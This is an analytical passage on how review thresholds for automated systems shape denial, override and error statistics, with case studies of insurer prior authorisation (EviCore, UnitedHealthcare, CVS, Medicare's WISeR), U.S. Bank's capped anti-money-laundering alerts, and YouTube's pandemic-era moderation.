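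Responding for EviCore, Cigna said EviCore used algorithms in some clinical programmes "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It said the teams who build the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. These statements could all be true even if the former employees are right, because moving the cut-off does not change the guidelines or how a reviewer applies them.

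Former employees, nearly all of whom spoke anonymously, are the source for both the movable cut-off and the motives for moving it. The 75% and 95% figures illustrate how the system works, and ProPublica does not report the cut-off for any named insurer or count denials before and after a change. It reports that EviCore denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas in full or in part, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage plans nationally. But this difference is weak evidence of the cut-off's effect, because EviCore specialises in costly procedures that insurers have more reason to question.

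### Why a clinician's denial is not an override

In the claims office, the software proposed paying or refusing each claim, so reviewers could override it. EviCore's algorithm makes no decision on the requests it passes to doctors, so a doctor who approves or denies one is not overriding an AI decision.

A company could still calculate an override rate, but counting denials is clearer because the override rate depends on how the company interprets a referral. If it treated each referral as a proposed denial, every approval by a clinician would be an override. It might instead treat each referral as a tentative approval, since most referred requests had a better than even chance of approval, and then every denial would be an override.

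Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests. The software gives 60,000 of them a score above 95%, 30,000 a score between 75% and 95%, and 10,000 a score below 75%. Half of the requests in the lowest group and a tenth of those in the middle group fail the coverage rules. Clinicians deny 90% of the requests that fail the rules and mistakenly deny 3% of those that meet them. (All of these figures are invented.)

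| Cut-off for automatic approval | Requests reviewed | Denials | Denial rate per reviewed request | Denial rate per request | Mistaken denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10,000 | 4,650 | 46.5% | 4.65% | 150 |
| 95% | 40,000 | 8,160 | 20.4% | 8.16% | 960 |

Raising the cut-off increases denials by 75%, but the denial rate per reviewed request falls by more than half because the added requests are easier to approve. The same arithmetic made the claims office's two override rates diverge. The insurer could truthfully announce that its clinicians now approve four in five of the requests they see, up from about half. The override rate would rise from 53.5% to 79.6% if it counted approvals, but fall from 46.5% to 20.4% if it counted denials.

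The extra denials are also less reliable. About 3% of denials in the lowest group are mistakes, compared with 23% in the middle group, although the clinicians are equally accurate in both. In the middle group, requests that meet the rules outnumber those that fail by nine to one, so even a small rate of mistaken denials affects many patients. Widening review denies 2,700 more requests that fail the rules and 810 more that meet them. Whether the savings justify the mistaken denials depends on how much harm those denials do.

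Federal inspectors found that 13% of a sample of Medicare Advantage requests denied in 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The comparable figure in the example with the 95% cut-off is just under 12%.

The example assumes that clinicians work as carefully when the queue is four times as long, which would take many more clinicians. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018 and quit after nine months, told ProPublica she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour.

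### What UnitedHealthcare's committee heard

The Senate investigators obtained minutes from a UnitedHealthcare committee that decides which services need prior authorisation. In March 2021, the committee saw a presentation on the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", named after the company's healthcare economics department. The model sorted requested procedures into those the company could approve automatically and those it would set aside for its review team. Its criteria included a service's current denial rate, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that automatic approval would save.

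In April, the committee heard that initial testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". In May, members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran Medicare Advantage plans. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some rules from automatic decision to human review.

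The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives no figure for either effect. Attendees at the April meeting also heard that a different tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, had cut review times by six to ten minutes per request by pointing clinicians to relevant evidence in the file. This time saving is easy to mistake for an effect of the auto authorization model.

If the company measured the denial rate per reviewed request, the rate could have risen because software took the easy approvals out of the queue, even if no additional patient received a denial. But according to the minutes, reviewers found evidence that the first review had missed, which suggests a real increase in denials. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials and that those using the technology denied requests more often. If the newly found evidence was sound, some of the additional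 denials corrected earlier mistakes.

Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose for all three types of facility in the data, so a shift between types can't explain the increase. However, the subcommittee does not show that the model caused it. In 2021, the company also began moving its Medicare Advantage post-acute cases to naviHealth, a sister company with its own algorithm for predicting how much care a patient needs. UnitedHealthcare told investigators that this algorithm did not decide prior authorisation requests for admission to facilities.

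A successful appeal of a denial is a kind of override, but it replaces one person's decision with another's. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to find post-acute cases likely to end in an appeal, so that the company could make "the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee suspected that this would help patients who were likely to appeal rather than everyone who was wrongly denied. If so, fewer denials would be overturned, but patients who never appeal would still be wrongly denied.

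### What an automatic approval is worth to CVS

In an October 2022 presentation, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. In the same presentation, CVS credited 225,000 denials of such requests with saving $2.5 billion in medical costs. Both figures cover all of the company's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage.

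That works out to about $76 for each automatic approval and $11,100 for each denial. By those averages, an insurer that cared only about money would send a request to a clinician whenever the chance of a denial exceeded 76 ÷ 11,100, or about 0.7%, and let the software approve alone only at scores above 99.3%. This is the same comparison as in Chow's rule, except that the "error" is an approval the insurer would rather not have given. The averages are a rough guide at best, since a borderline denial may save much more or less than a typical one.

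In a 2019 test, CVS used a model to predict the chance of approval for nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. It ran the model once with a setting to "maximize savings" and once with a setting to "maximize auto-approvals". CVS counted a mistake whenever the model approved a request that its staff thought they should have denied.

| Setting | Mistake rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
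| Maximize savings | 1.5% | About $3.6 million saved |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | More than $400,000 lost |

The difference of 0.6 percentage points added more than $8 million in medical costs, or roughly $2,700 for each extra mistake. At that cost per mistake and the same $76 of labour, the break-even score is about 97%. Both estimates are above the higher of the two EviCore cut-offs, so an insurer could prefer wide review for ordinary financial reasons. The model made mistakes far more often on post-acute admissions (5.2%) than on acute hospital admissions (0.5%), and a later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2.0% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

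CVS said it did not use these models to decide admissions in the years the investigation covered. It began using one in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only. It also said that it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically, and that its technology could not issue final denials. Reviewers could see the software's recommendations, but CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read or rely on them.

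In another set of emails, a superior replied to a CVS manager who had set a goal for how often requests went on to doctors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations read the reply as tying the success of cutting "unnecessary" referrals to the doctors' denial rates, and warned that this could pressure doctors to deny requests. Tracking denial rates can have a harmless purpose, since referring requests that are always approved wastes doctors' time. But the rate would rise whether the routing improved or the doctors became harsher.

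### Stable denial rates, changing queues

An insurer can also widen review by requiring permission more often. Between 2019 and 2022, post-acute requests at CVS rose by 57.5%, while enrolment grew by about 40%. The denial rate, calculated from the subcommittee's table, rose only from 24.1% to 25.9%, but the number of denials rose by about 70%, from roughly 36,000 to 61,000. Some of the growth may reflect sicker patients or more hospital referrals rather than a policy choice.

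Humana's steady rate hid a change in the other direction. During the pandemic, it suspended prior authorisation for skilled nursing facilities in parts of the country, and requests for those facilities fell from 80,300 in 2019 to 49,716 in 2020. Humana had been denying very few of these requests.

| Type of facility | Denial rate, 2019 | Denial rate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% |
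| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% |
| All three combined | 20.7% | 20.2% |

Humana denied a much smaller share of requests for every type of facility. Its combined denial rate barely changed, however, because the easiest requests were no longer in the queue.

### Clinician-denial laws

All three insurers told the Senate investigators that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every denial. By early 2026, some states also had laws that barred AI alone from denying a request on grounds of medical necessity. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states with such laws in force.

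A law that requires clinicians to make denials removes the lower of the two thresholds in Muric and Minton's design, below which the software denies requests automatically. The company can still choose the upper threshold, above which the software approves requests automatically. In the worked example, the insurer complies with a cut-off of either 75% or 95%, although the higher cut-off produces over six times as many mistaken denials. An insurer that approved nothing automatically would also comply.

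The clinician's signature still matters because someone may notice what the software missed in a request that would otherwise be denied automatically. Signing each denial also takes some of a clinician's time, which gives an insurer a reason to approve cheap treatments without review. The CVS figures suggest that this reason is weak for treatments that cost thousands of dollars.

A clinician's signature also means less if the clinician merely follows the software. The Senate investigators accepted that the insurers' claim about approvals "may be true as a technical matter", but suspected that some insurers were pressing reviewers to follow algorithmic recommendations. They wanted insurers to disclose how they use predictive technology. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had already rejected requests to make insurers report the software and AI tools behind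 each decision, saying the benefit did not justify the effort.

Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a reviewing company for reducing payments, and he doubted that such a company would evaluate requests objectively, as the law requires.

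Insurers must now publish some prior authorization figures. In 2025, the denial rate was 12% for Medicare Advantage insurers, 14% for insurers running Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 18% for those selling plans on the public marketplaces, according to an analysis by the health research group KFF, summarised in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. KFF said the figures are too aggregated to show which services insurers rejected. Such totals can hide details, as CVS's steady denial rate shows.

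### WISeR

In January 2026, Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in its traditional programme, where doctors had rarely needed permission. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 41 types of service in six states, including steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests, one in each state. Under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a denial. CMS wants the companies to move towards "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but those rules do not set a confidence level that the software must reach before it approves a request alone.

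The companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. They lose the payment for a denial if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and CMS audits their accuracy. But according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS, poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company may therefore lose little or nothing for a wrongful denial that nobody appeals.

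According to the same records, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Virtix, the company for Washington, denied more requests than it approved in roughly the first three months. Innovaccer's plan complied with the clinician rule because it involved no denials, and Virtix's denials complied with the same rule if a clinician reviewed each one.

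The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of thresholds, because the states differ in their patients and in some of the services covered, and the companies' cut-offs are not public. It is also unclear how far Innovaccer followed its plan, since doctors in Ohio were still complaining in March about long waits for answers. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a CMS letter that month cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance.

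In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both percentages describe the same requests, about 58% of those not approved at first were approved later. This figure may overstate how often physicians overrode the AI, because the first step may only have passed some requests to a physician without denying them, and other requests may have been approved because doctors resubmitted them with missing documents. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what to submit. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* reports that the company's software also warns doctors about missing information to make automatic approval more likely. This can reduce the number of requests sent for review even if the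 escalation threshold stays the same.

Under WISeR, CMS planned to exempt doctors from review starting in July 2026 if they win approval for at least 90% of their requests, which is known as gold carding. The exemption is based on the doctor's record instead of the score of each request, and it would raise the denial rate among reviewed requests even if every clinician behaved as before. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 requests come from doctors who win approval 95% of the time and 6,000 from doctors who win it 70% of the time, the denial rate is 20% before the first group becomes exempt and 30% afterwards.

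The first published study of WISeR measured how much treatment patients received rather than how many requests were denied. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records up to June 2026 to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) points out that the data include patients outside Medicare, so the figures do not isolate the people the programme covers. Hannah Neprash, lead author of the WISeR study, said the researchers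 could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

Doctors may have stopped requesting some care. In Vermont, where EviCore reviewed scans for the state's Medicaid programme, requests for heart scans fell by 38% in little more than a year, according to ProPublica. EviCore attributes such declines to fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors blame the difficulty of fighting the company. Requests that doctors never submit are not scored or sent to a clinician, and denial rates don't include them.

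Congress may end WISeR before researchers can answer Neprash's question. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a spending bill that would end its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that kept WISeR running expires on December 11.

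## U.S. Bank: a cap on the alerts investigators saw

There is better evidence about the cases a threshold excluded from review at U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, than at EviCore. U.S. Bank staff regularly investigated a sample of cases that had just missed review, and federal authorities published the results in 2018.

### From transactions to reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The duty covers transactions of at least $5,000 if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank normally has 30 days from detection to file a suspicious activity report, which police and prosecutors can use to open or extend an investigation.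 Banks file these reports on suspicion and don't need proof of a crime.

From 2004, U.S. Bank used a commercial system called SearchSpace to select accounts for investigators to examine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes the two tools the bank ran in it. Security Blanket scored activity each month by how unusual it was for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 "queries", rules that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator examined each alerted account and either filed a report or closed the alert.

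The software was therefore a collection of rules and scores, which is different from what most people now call AI. People at the bank decided how many of its alerts investigators would see.

### Caps set by staffing

On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of an alert for every account above a chosen level of risk. The quota determined the escalation threshold, as the limit of 200 payments a day did for the fraud team. The bank cut the quota from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, the usual justification in internal memos was that investigators should concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity.

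That trade-off would have been reasonable if the bank had not also capped alerts from the six queries that raised the most. For several queries on wire transfers, it used an informal triage process to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, these queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly counting some twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

A "90-day rule" also removed cases. If an account had triggered an alert in the previous 90 days, the queries did not raise another, no matter how suspicious the new activity was or whether the earlier alert had led to a report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of three queries, which concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Unlike a cap, this rule could keep the most suspicious accounts out of the queue.

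For much of the period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators, with about 30 as late as 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of query alerts the team worked depended increasingly on staffing levels and added, "This is a risk item." In Wang and Rachev's model, narrowing review is the right response to a long queue, but team size is fixed. U.S. Bank could have hired more people, and by 2018 it had 228 employees whose duties included investigating alerts.

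In 2012, a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the cap on Security Blanket. The bank removed it in February 2013 but replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which staff had chosen to keep the number of alerts at about 500. Monthly totals then ranged from 380 to 610. Investigators therefore saw about as many accounts as before, although the bank had nominally replaced a quota with a risk-based threshold. Most of the caps on queries stayed until 2014.

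Few people outside the compliance department knew about the alert caps. The bank's main regulator, the OCC, had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff, and the officials avoided telling the agency about the caps. In 2013, new compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive, but the executive who had long overseen compliance removed the references to the caps.

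### Testing just below the cap

From at least 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several queries. Each month, staff took a small sample of items that fell less than 10% outside the alert threshold and gave them to investigators, who decided whether to file a report. If many sampled items led to reports, the threshold was keeping suspicious activity out of the queue.

By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items and filed reports on 17. The anti-money-laundering officer gave this rate as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, although 17 out of 47 is 36%. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 24% and 50%, if staff drew the sample at random. In the memo, the anti-money-laundering officer warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should work more queries, and asked for a meeting about staffing. Nobody answered, and the officer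 wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

The results in November 2011 were worse. According to FinCEN, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in the tests over the previous year had led to a report. The employee who ran the tests gave averages of 30% to 80% for the four queries tested. Both can be true if 50% is the average across the queries. At 50%, the bank could have expected about one more report for every two extra investigations just below its caps.

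Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012, the bank stopped testing. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold and receive a normal review. This explanation was based on a small sample in which fewer than half had crossed, and it did not account for how long the others had waited. In the *Statement of Facts*, the bank's parent company agreed that the explanation was a pretext and that the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity it lacked the staff to pursue.

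The tests covered only items immediately below the threshold. They were a good guide to what slightly wider review would have found, but not to how many of all the unreviewed accounts were suspicious. Estimating that number requires a different kind of sample.

In 2014, a consultant working for the bank examined accounts below both kinds of cap. Of 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013, 26 (38%) were "productive or potentially productive", meaning the consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity. For Security Blanket, the figure was 21 of 97 (about 22%). This standard is looser than the one for filing a report, and the difference may affect the results substantially. The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the Security Blanket quota at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. The higher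 quota would have added at most 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so at least 3.4% of the extra alerts would have led to a report. That minimum is far below the 50% that the bank found just below its caps on queries. Results from one tool and standard are therefore a weak guide to results from another, even within the same bank.

### The late reports

In October 2015, the bank accepted an order from the OCC and began re-examining old transactions. These reviews generated 24,179 new alerts and led the bank to file 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. Only some of the late reports were related to the caps.

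| Subject of the look-back | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | Over $12 million |

FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, the sum of the first two rows, to alert suppression. This figure may overstate the effect of the caps. The 987 reports came partly from lifting the caps and partly from expanding what the queries covered. The 541 come from a period that began more than a year after the bank had started to lift the caps, and FinCEN does not explain the connection. But each look-back examined only six-month periods, and the caps had been in place for at least five years, so the bank probably failed to file many more than 1,528 reports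 because of them.

Across all the look-backs, about 9% of the new alerts led to a report, compared with 50% in the 2011 tests. The two figures are compatible because the tests took the cases nearest the threshold, while the look-backs also covered failures unrelated to the caps and presumably reached further down the ranking.

The penalties came to $613 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a forfeiture of $453 million, $75 million for the OCC and $70 million for FinCEN, and the Federal Reserve (2018) imposed another $15 million. FinCEN had set its own penalty at $185 million but credited payments under the criminal settlement towards it. The penalties also covered conduct unrelated to the caps, such as leaving Western Union transfers by non-customers unmonitored and filing thousands of inaccurate reports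 on cash transactions. The bank's chief executive, Andy Cecere, responded that "our culture of ethics and integrity demands that we do better", according to Bend Bulletin's *U.S. Bank to pay $613M* (2018). FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 and said that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

### Why a tighter cap makes the software look more accurate

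An alert flags an account as suspicious. An investigator who closes it without filing a report rejects the flag, so the share of reviewed alerts closed this way works like an override rate. Banks often call these closed alerts false positives.

Suppose investigators would report 60% of the 500 highest-scoring accounts each month, 40% of the next 500 and 20% of the 500 after that. These report rates are invented, but the caps resemble U.S. Bank's.

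| Monthly cap | Reports filed | Alerts closed | Share of alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 600 | 900 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 40% |

Cutting the cap from 1,500 alerts to 500 lowers the closure rate from 60% to 40% and halves the number of reports the bank files. The software ranks accounts exactly as before, but a manager could present the lower closure rate as a sharp fall in false alarms.

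In the claims office, narrowing review raised the override rate per reviewed case because the software sent people the proposals with the lowest confidence scores. A monitoring system sends investigators the accounts with the highest suspicion scores, so a shorter queue has a larger share of alerts they will agree with and a lower override rate. Comparing override rates between organisations therefore requires knowing whether cases are routed by uncertainty or by suspicion.

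It is impossible to confirm whether U.S. Bank's caps had this effect, because neither FinCEN's assessment nor the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint gives the report rate among the alerts above the caps. The December 2009 memo mentions "significant increases" in "query effectiveness". If this means that a larger share of query alerts led to reports, tighter caps would produce that increase, but so would better queries or more crime.

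The missing rate, the share of alerts just above the caps that investigators reported, matters more for judging the software than for judging the caps. If it was also about 50%, the ranking did little to separate suspicious accounts from innocent ones in that range, whereas a rate of 90% would mean the ranking worked well. In either case, half of the sampled alerts just below the caps deserved a report, and the bank had chosen not to look at the unsampled ones.

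Analysts also close some alerts that were correct. In April 2011, SearchSpace raised an alert on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business. The analyst asked the local branch about the transactions, and an employee replied that contacting the customer might risk a "valuable relationship". With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert before getting answers, so the bank's statistics would have counted it as a false alarm. The bank filed no report on Tucker until prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013. In 2017, a jury convicted him of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering.

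### Machine learning behind the rules

Some banks now use a machine-learning model to score the alerts that rules like U.S. Bank's queries raise. The model, trained on past investigations, estimates how likely each alert is to end in a report. A bank can use these estimates to rank the alerts in investigators' queue, or it can let the software close the lowest-scoring ones. The results can be similar, because if investigators never reach the end of the queue, nobody reads the alerts ranked last, and the bank has in effect imposed a cap.

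Suppose the bank in the example reviews 1,500 alerts a month and then lets a model close the last 500. The closure rate among reviewed alerts drops from 60% to 50%, and the bank loses 100 reports a month. A better model might pick 500 alerts of which only ten deserved a report. The closure rate would then be 41%, and the bank would lose ten reports. Both models reduce the false alarms investigators see. To find out how many reports each model loses, the bank must have people investigate a sample of the alerts that model closed.

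Such a model also has the same blind spots as the old thresholds, because it learns from cases that investigators examined. If U.S. Bank had trained one on its files from 2009 to 2013, the model would have had almost no outcomes for accounts below the caps. Those few would have come mainly from the small test samples, which the bank stopped collecting in 2012.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule for anti-money-laundering programmes that encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Another firm, Paul, Weiss, says the proposal is meant to reward activities that demonstrably make a programme effective, including effective use of AI monitoring tools. The proposal does not show how many banks already let a model close alerts, or at what score.

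### What supervisors expect of threshold testing

While the caps were in force, regulators expected a bank's managers to test their alert thresholds, document why those thresholds suited the bank's risks, and have the system independently validated. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered staffing-based alert caps reckless. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the bank examiners' manual, still has examiners check whether monitoring systems use reasonable filtering criteria and whether someone independent has verified the programming.

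When US bank regulators replaced their guidance on statistical models in April 2026, they also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that nothing replaced the statement.

The new guidance still keeps outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. But a bank learns what happened only on the accounts its investigators examined, so it could analyze its alerts thoroughly and learn nothing about the accounts just below the cap. A below-threshold test would fill this gap, but the guidance lets the bank choose its method.

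The guidance also covers only some monitoring tools. The Federal Reserve excludes fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, so queries like U.S. Bank's would probably fall outside it. The guidance covers a machine-learning model that ranks alerts but excludes AI agents, so an agent that investigates and closes alerts is left to the bank's own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

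Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The case against U.S. Bank was based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which the new guidance does not change.

FinCEN's proposed rule could matter more. It would have banks direct their resources towards higher risks. Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* says the rule aims to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based design. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Under such a rule, a bank could probably defend a threshold that left some suspicious activity unreviewed if it had weighed the risk. It would be much harder to defend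 a cap that was based on the number of staff, when half of the tested cases below it led to reports.

The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July 2026 that would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (October 26, 2026) reported no final version of either rule. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version.

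## YouTube and Meta: removal thresholds moved in opposite directions

When U.S. Bank had too few investigators, it left most of its alerts unread and took no action on them. YouTube ran short of reviewers in 2020 and instead let its software remove videos that nobody had time to check. In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction from YouTube and began requiring higher confidence from its software before a removal. Both companies then reported large changes in mistakes or reversals, but it is hard to tell how much of either change came from the threshold.

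### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules and passes them to human reviewers, who decide. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. The software acts alone only where YouTube has "a high degree of certainty", as with spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected.

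When the pandemic sent reviewers home in March 2020, YouTube let its software remove more videos without prior human review, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Software was the first to detect 95% of removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

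The table combines removal and reinstatement figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* with the appeal counts that MyJoyOnline reported. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
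| Reinstatements per appeal | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals per removal | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements per removal | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals doubled because removals doubled and uploaders appealed nearly the same share of them. Reinstatements per appeal and reinstatements per removal, which correspond to the two override rates, therefore rose by nearly the same factor.

Reinstating a video that software removed is an override, but the table leaves out most of the overrides YouTube's staff made. In an ordinary quarter, a reviewer who clears a flagged video corrects the software before the video comes down, and the appeal statistics don't include that correction. In the second quarter of 2020, some of those videos came down before anyone reviewed them, and a person would look at one only if its uploader appealed. Reinstatements rose by about 120,000, far fewer than the millions of flags that reviewers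 normally reject. The total number of corrections people made may well have fallen while the published reversal rate doubled.

### How many removals were mistakes?

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the result depends heavily on which uploaders appealed. If every reinstatement was right, at least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were mistakes. The true share is higher if any wrongly removed videos weren't appealed. If appealed videos were typical of all removals, about half of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes, but this would require uploaders to appeal just as often when their video broke the rules as when it didn't.

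Let m be the share of removals that were mistakes, a the chance that the uploader of a harmless video appeals, and b the chance that the uploader of a violating video appeals. If the staff who hear appeals always get them right, then

appeals per removal = m × a + (1 − m) × b

reinstatements per appeal = m × a ÷ (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

YouTube's figures give the left side of both equations but leave three unknowns, so very different values of m fit the second quarter equally well.

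| Share of removals that were mistakes (m) | Wronged uploaders who appeal (a) | Other uploaders who appeal (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Comparing the two quarters doesn't show whether a larger share of removals were mistaken, either. If about 7% of uploaders whose videos were removed by mistake appealed in both quarters, the share of mistaken removals roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. But it could also have stayed at 5% if the share of those uploaders who appealed rose from 15% to 28%.

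Some evidence suggests that the mix of people appealing did change. Failed appeals fell from 2.2% of removals to 1.4%. If uploaders of violating videos had appealed at the same rate as before, more than a third of the second quarter's removals would have been mistakes. It is more likely that a smaller share of them appealed. YouTube had stopped issuing strikes for videos it removed without human review, except where it was very confident of a violation. A strike stops a channel from posting for a week, and a channel with three strikes in 90 days is terminated. Without that threat, an uploader with a weak case had less to gain from appealing. Fewer weak appeals would raise the success rate even if removals were as accurate as before.

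The figures have other weaknesses. The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter* (2020) points out that some of the reinstated videos may have been appealed in an earlier quarter, so dividing one quarter's reinstatements by its appeals is only approximate. YouTube also put extra staff on appeals, which may have sped up decisions and changed how lenient they were.

An earlier baseline is even harder to use. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements for the last quarter of 2019, a success rate of 22%. In June 2020, YouTube stopped counting appeals against lesser penalties such as age restrictions, and corrected the 2019 quarter's reinstatement total because it included videos that had never gone back up.

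Mistaken removals probably became more common, since YouTube said in advance that it expected them and afterwards that it had accepted them. The appeals are consistent with that account but don't show how many removals were mistaken.

YouTube's Violative View Rate doesn't depend on appeals. Reviewers watch a sample of viewed videos, and YouTube estimates what share of views went to videos it should have removed. The measure can show harmful videos that YouTube missed, but not how many harmless ones it removed. Because of the same staff shortage, YouTube could not review every sampled video for the last two weeks of March 2020 and the first two of April, and it warned that part of the data might be unrepresentative.

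### Priest and Klein on the cases that reach court

Legal scholars had found the same problem in trials. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that disputes that go to trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes". Most disputes end without a trial, and the ones the parties settle differ from the ones they take to trial.

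In their model, every dispute has a position on a line, set by how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and the defendant wins every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where the case lies. Each estimates its position with some random error and converts that into a probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial only if

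plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of a trial ÷ damages

The extra cost is what the two sides together would spend on a trial beyond the cost of settling. If a trial costs an extra $20,000 and the damages are $100,000, the parties go to trial only when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

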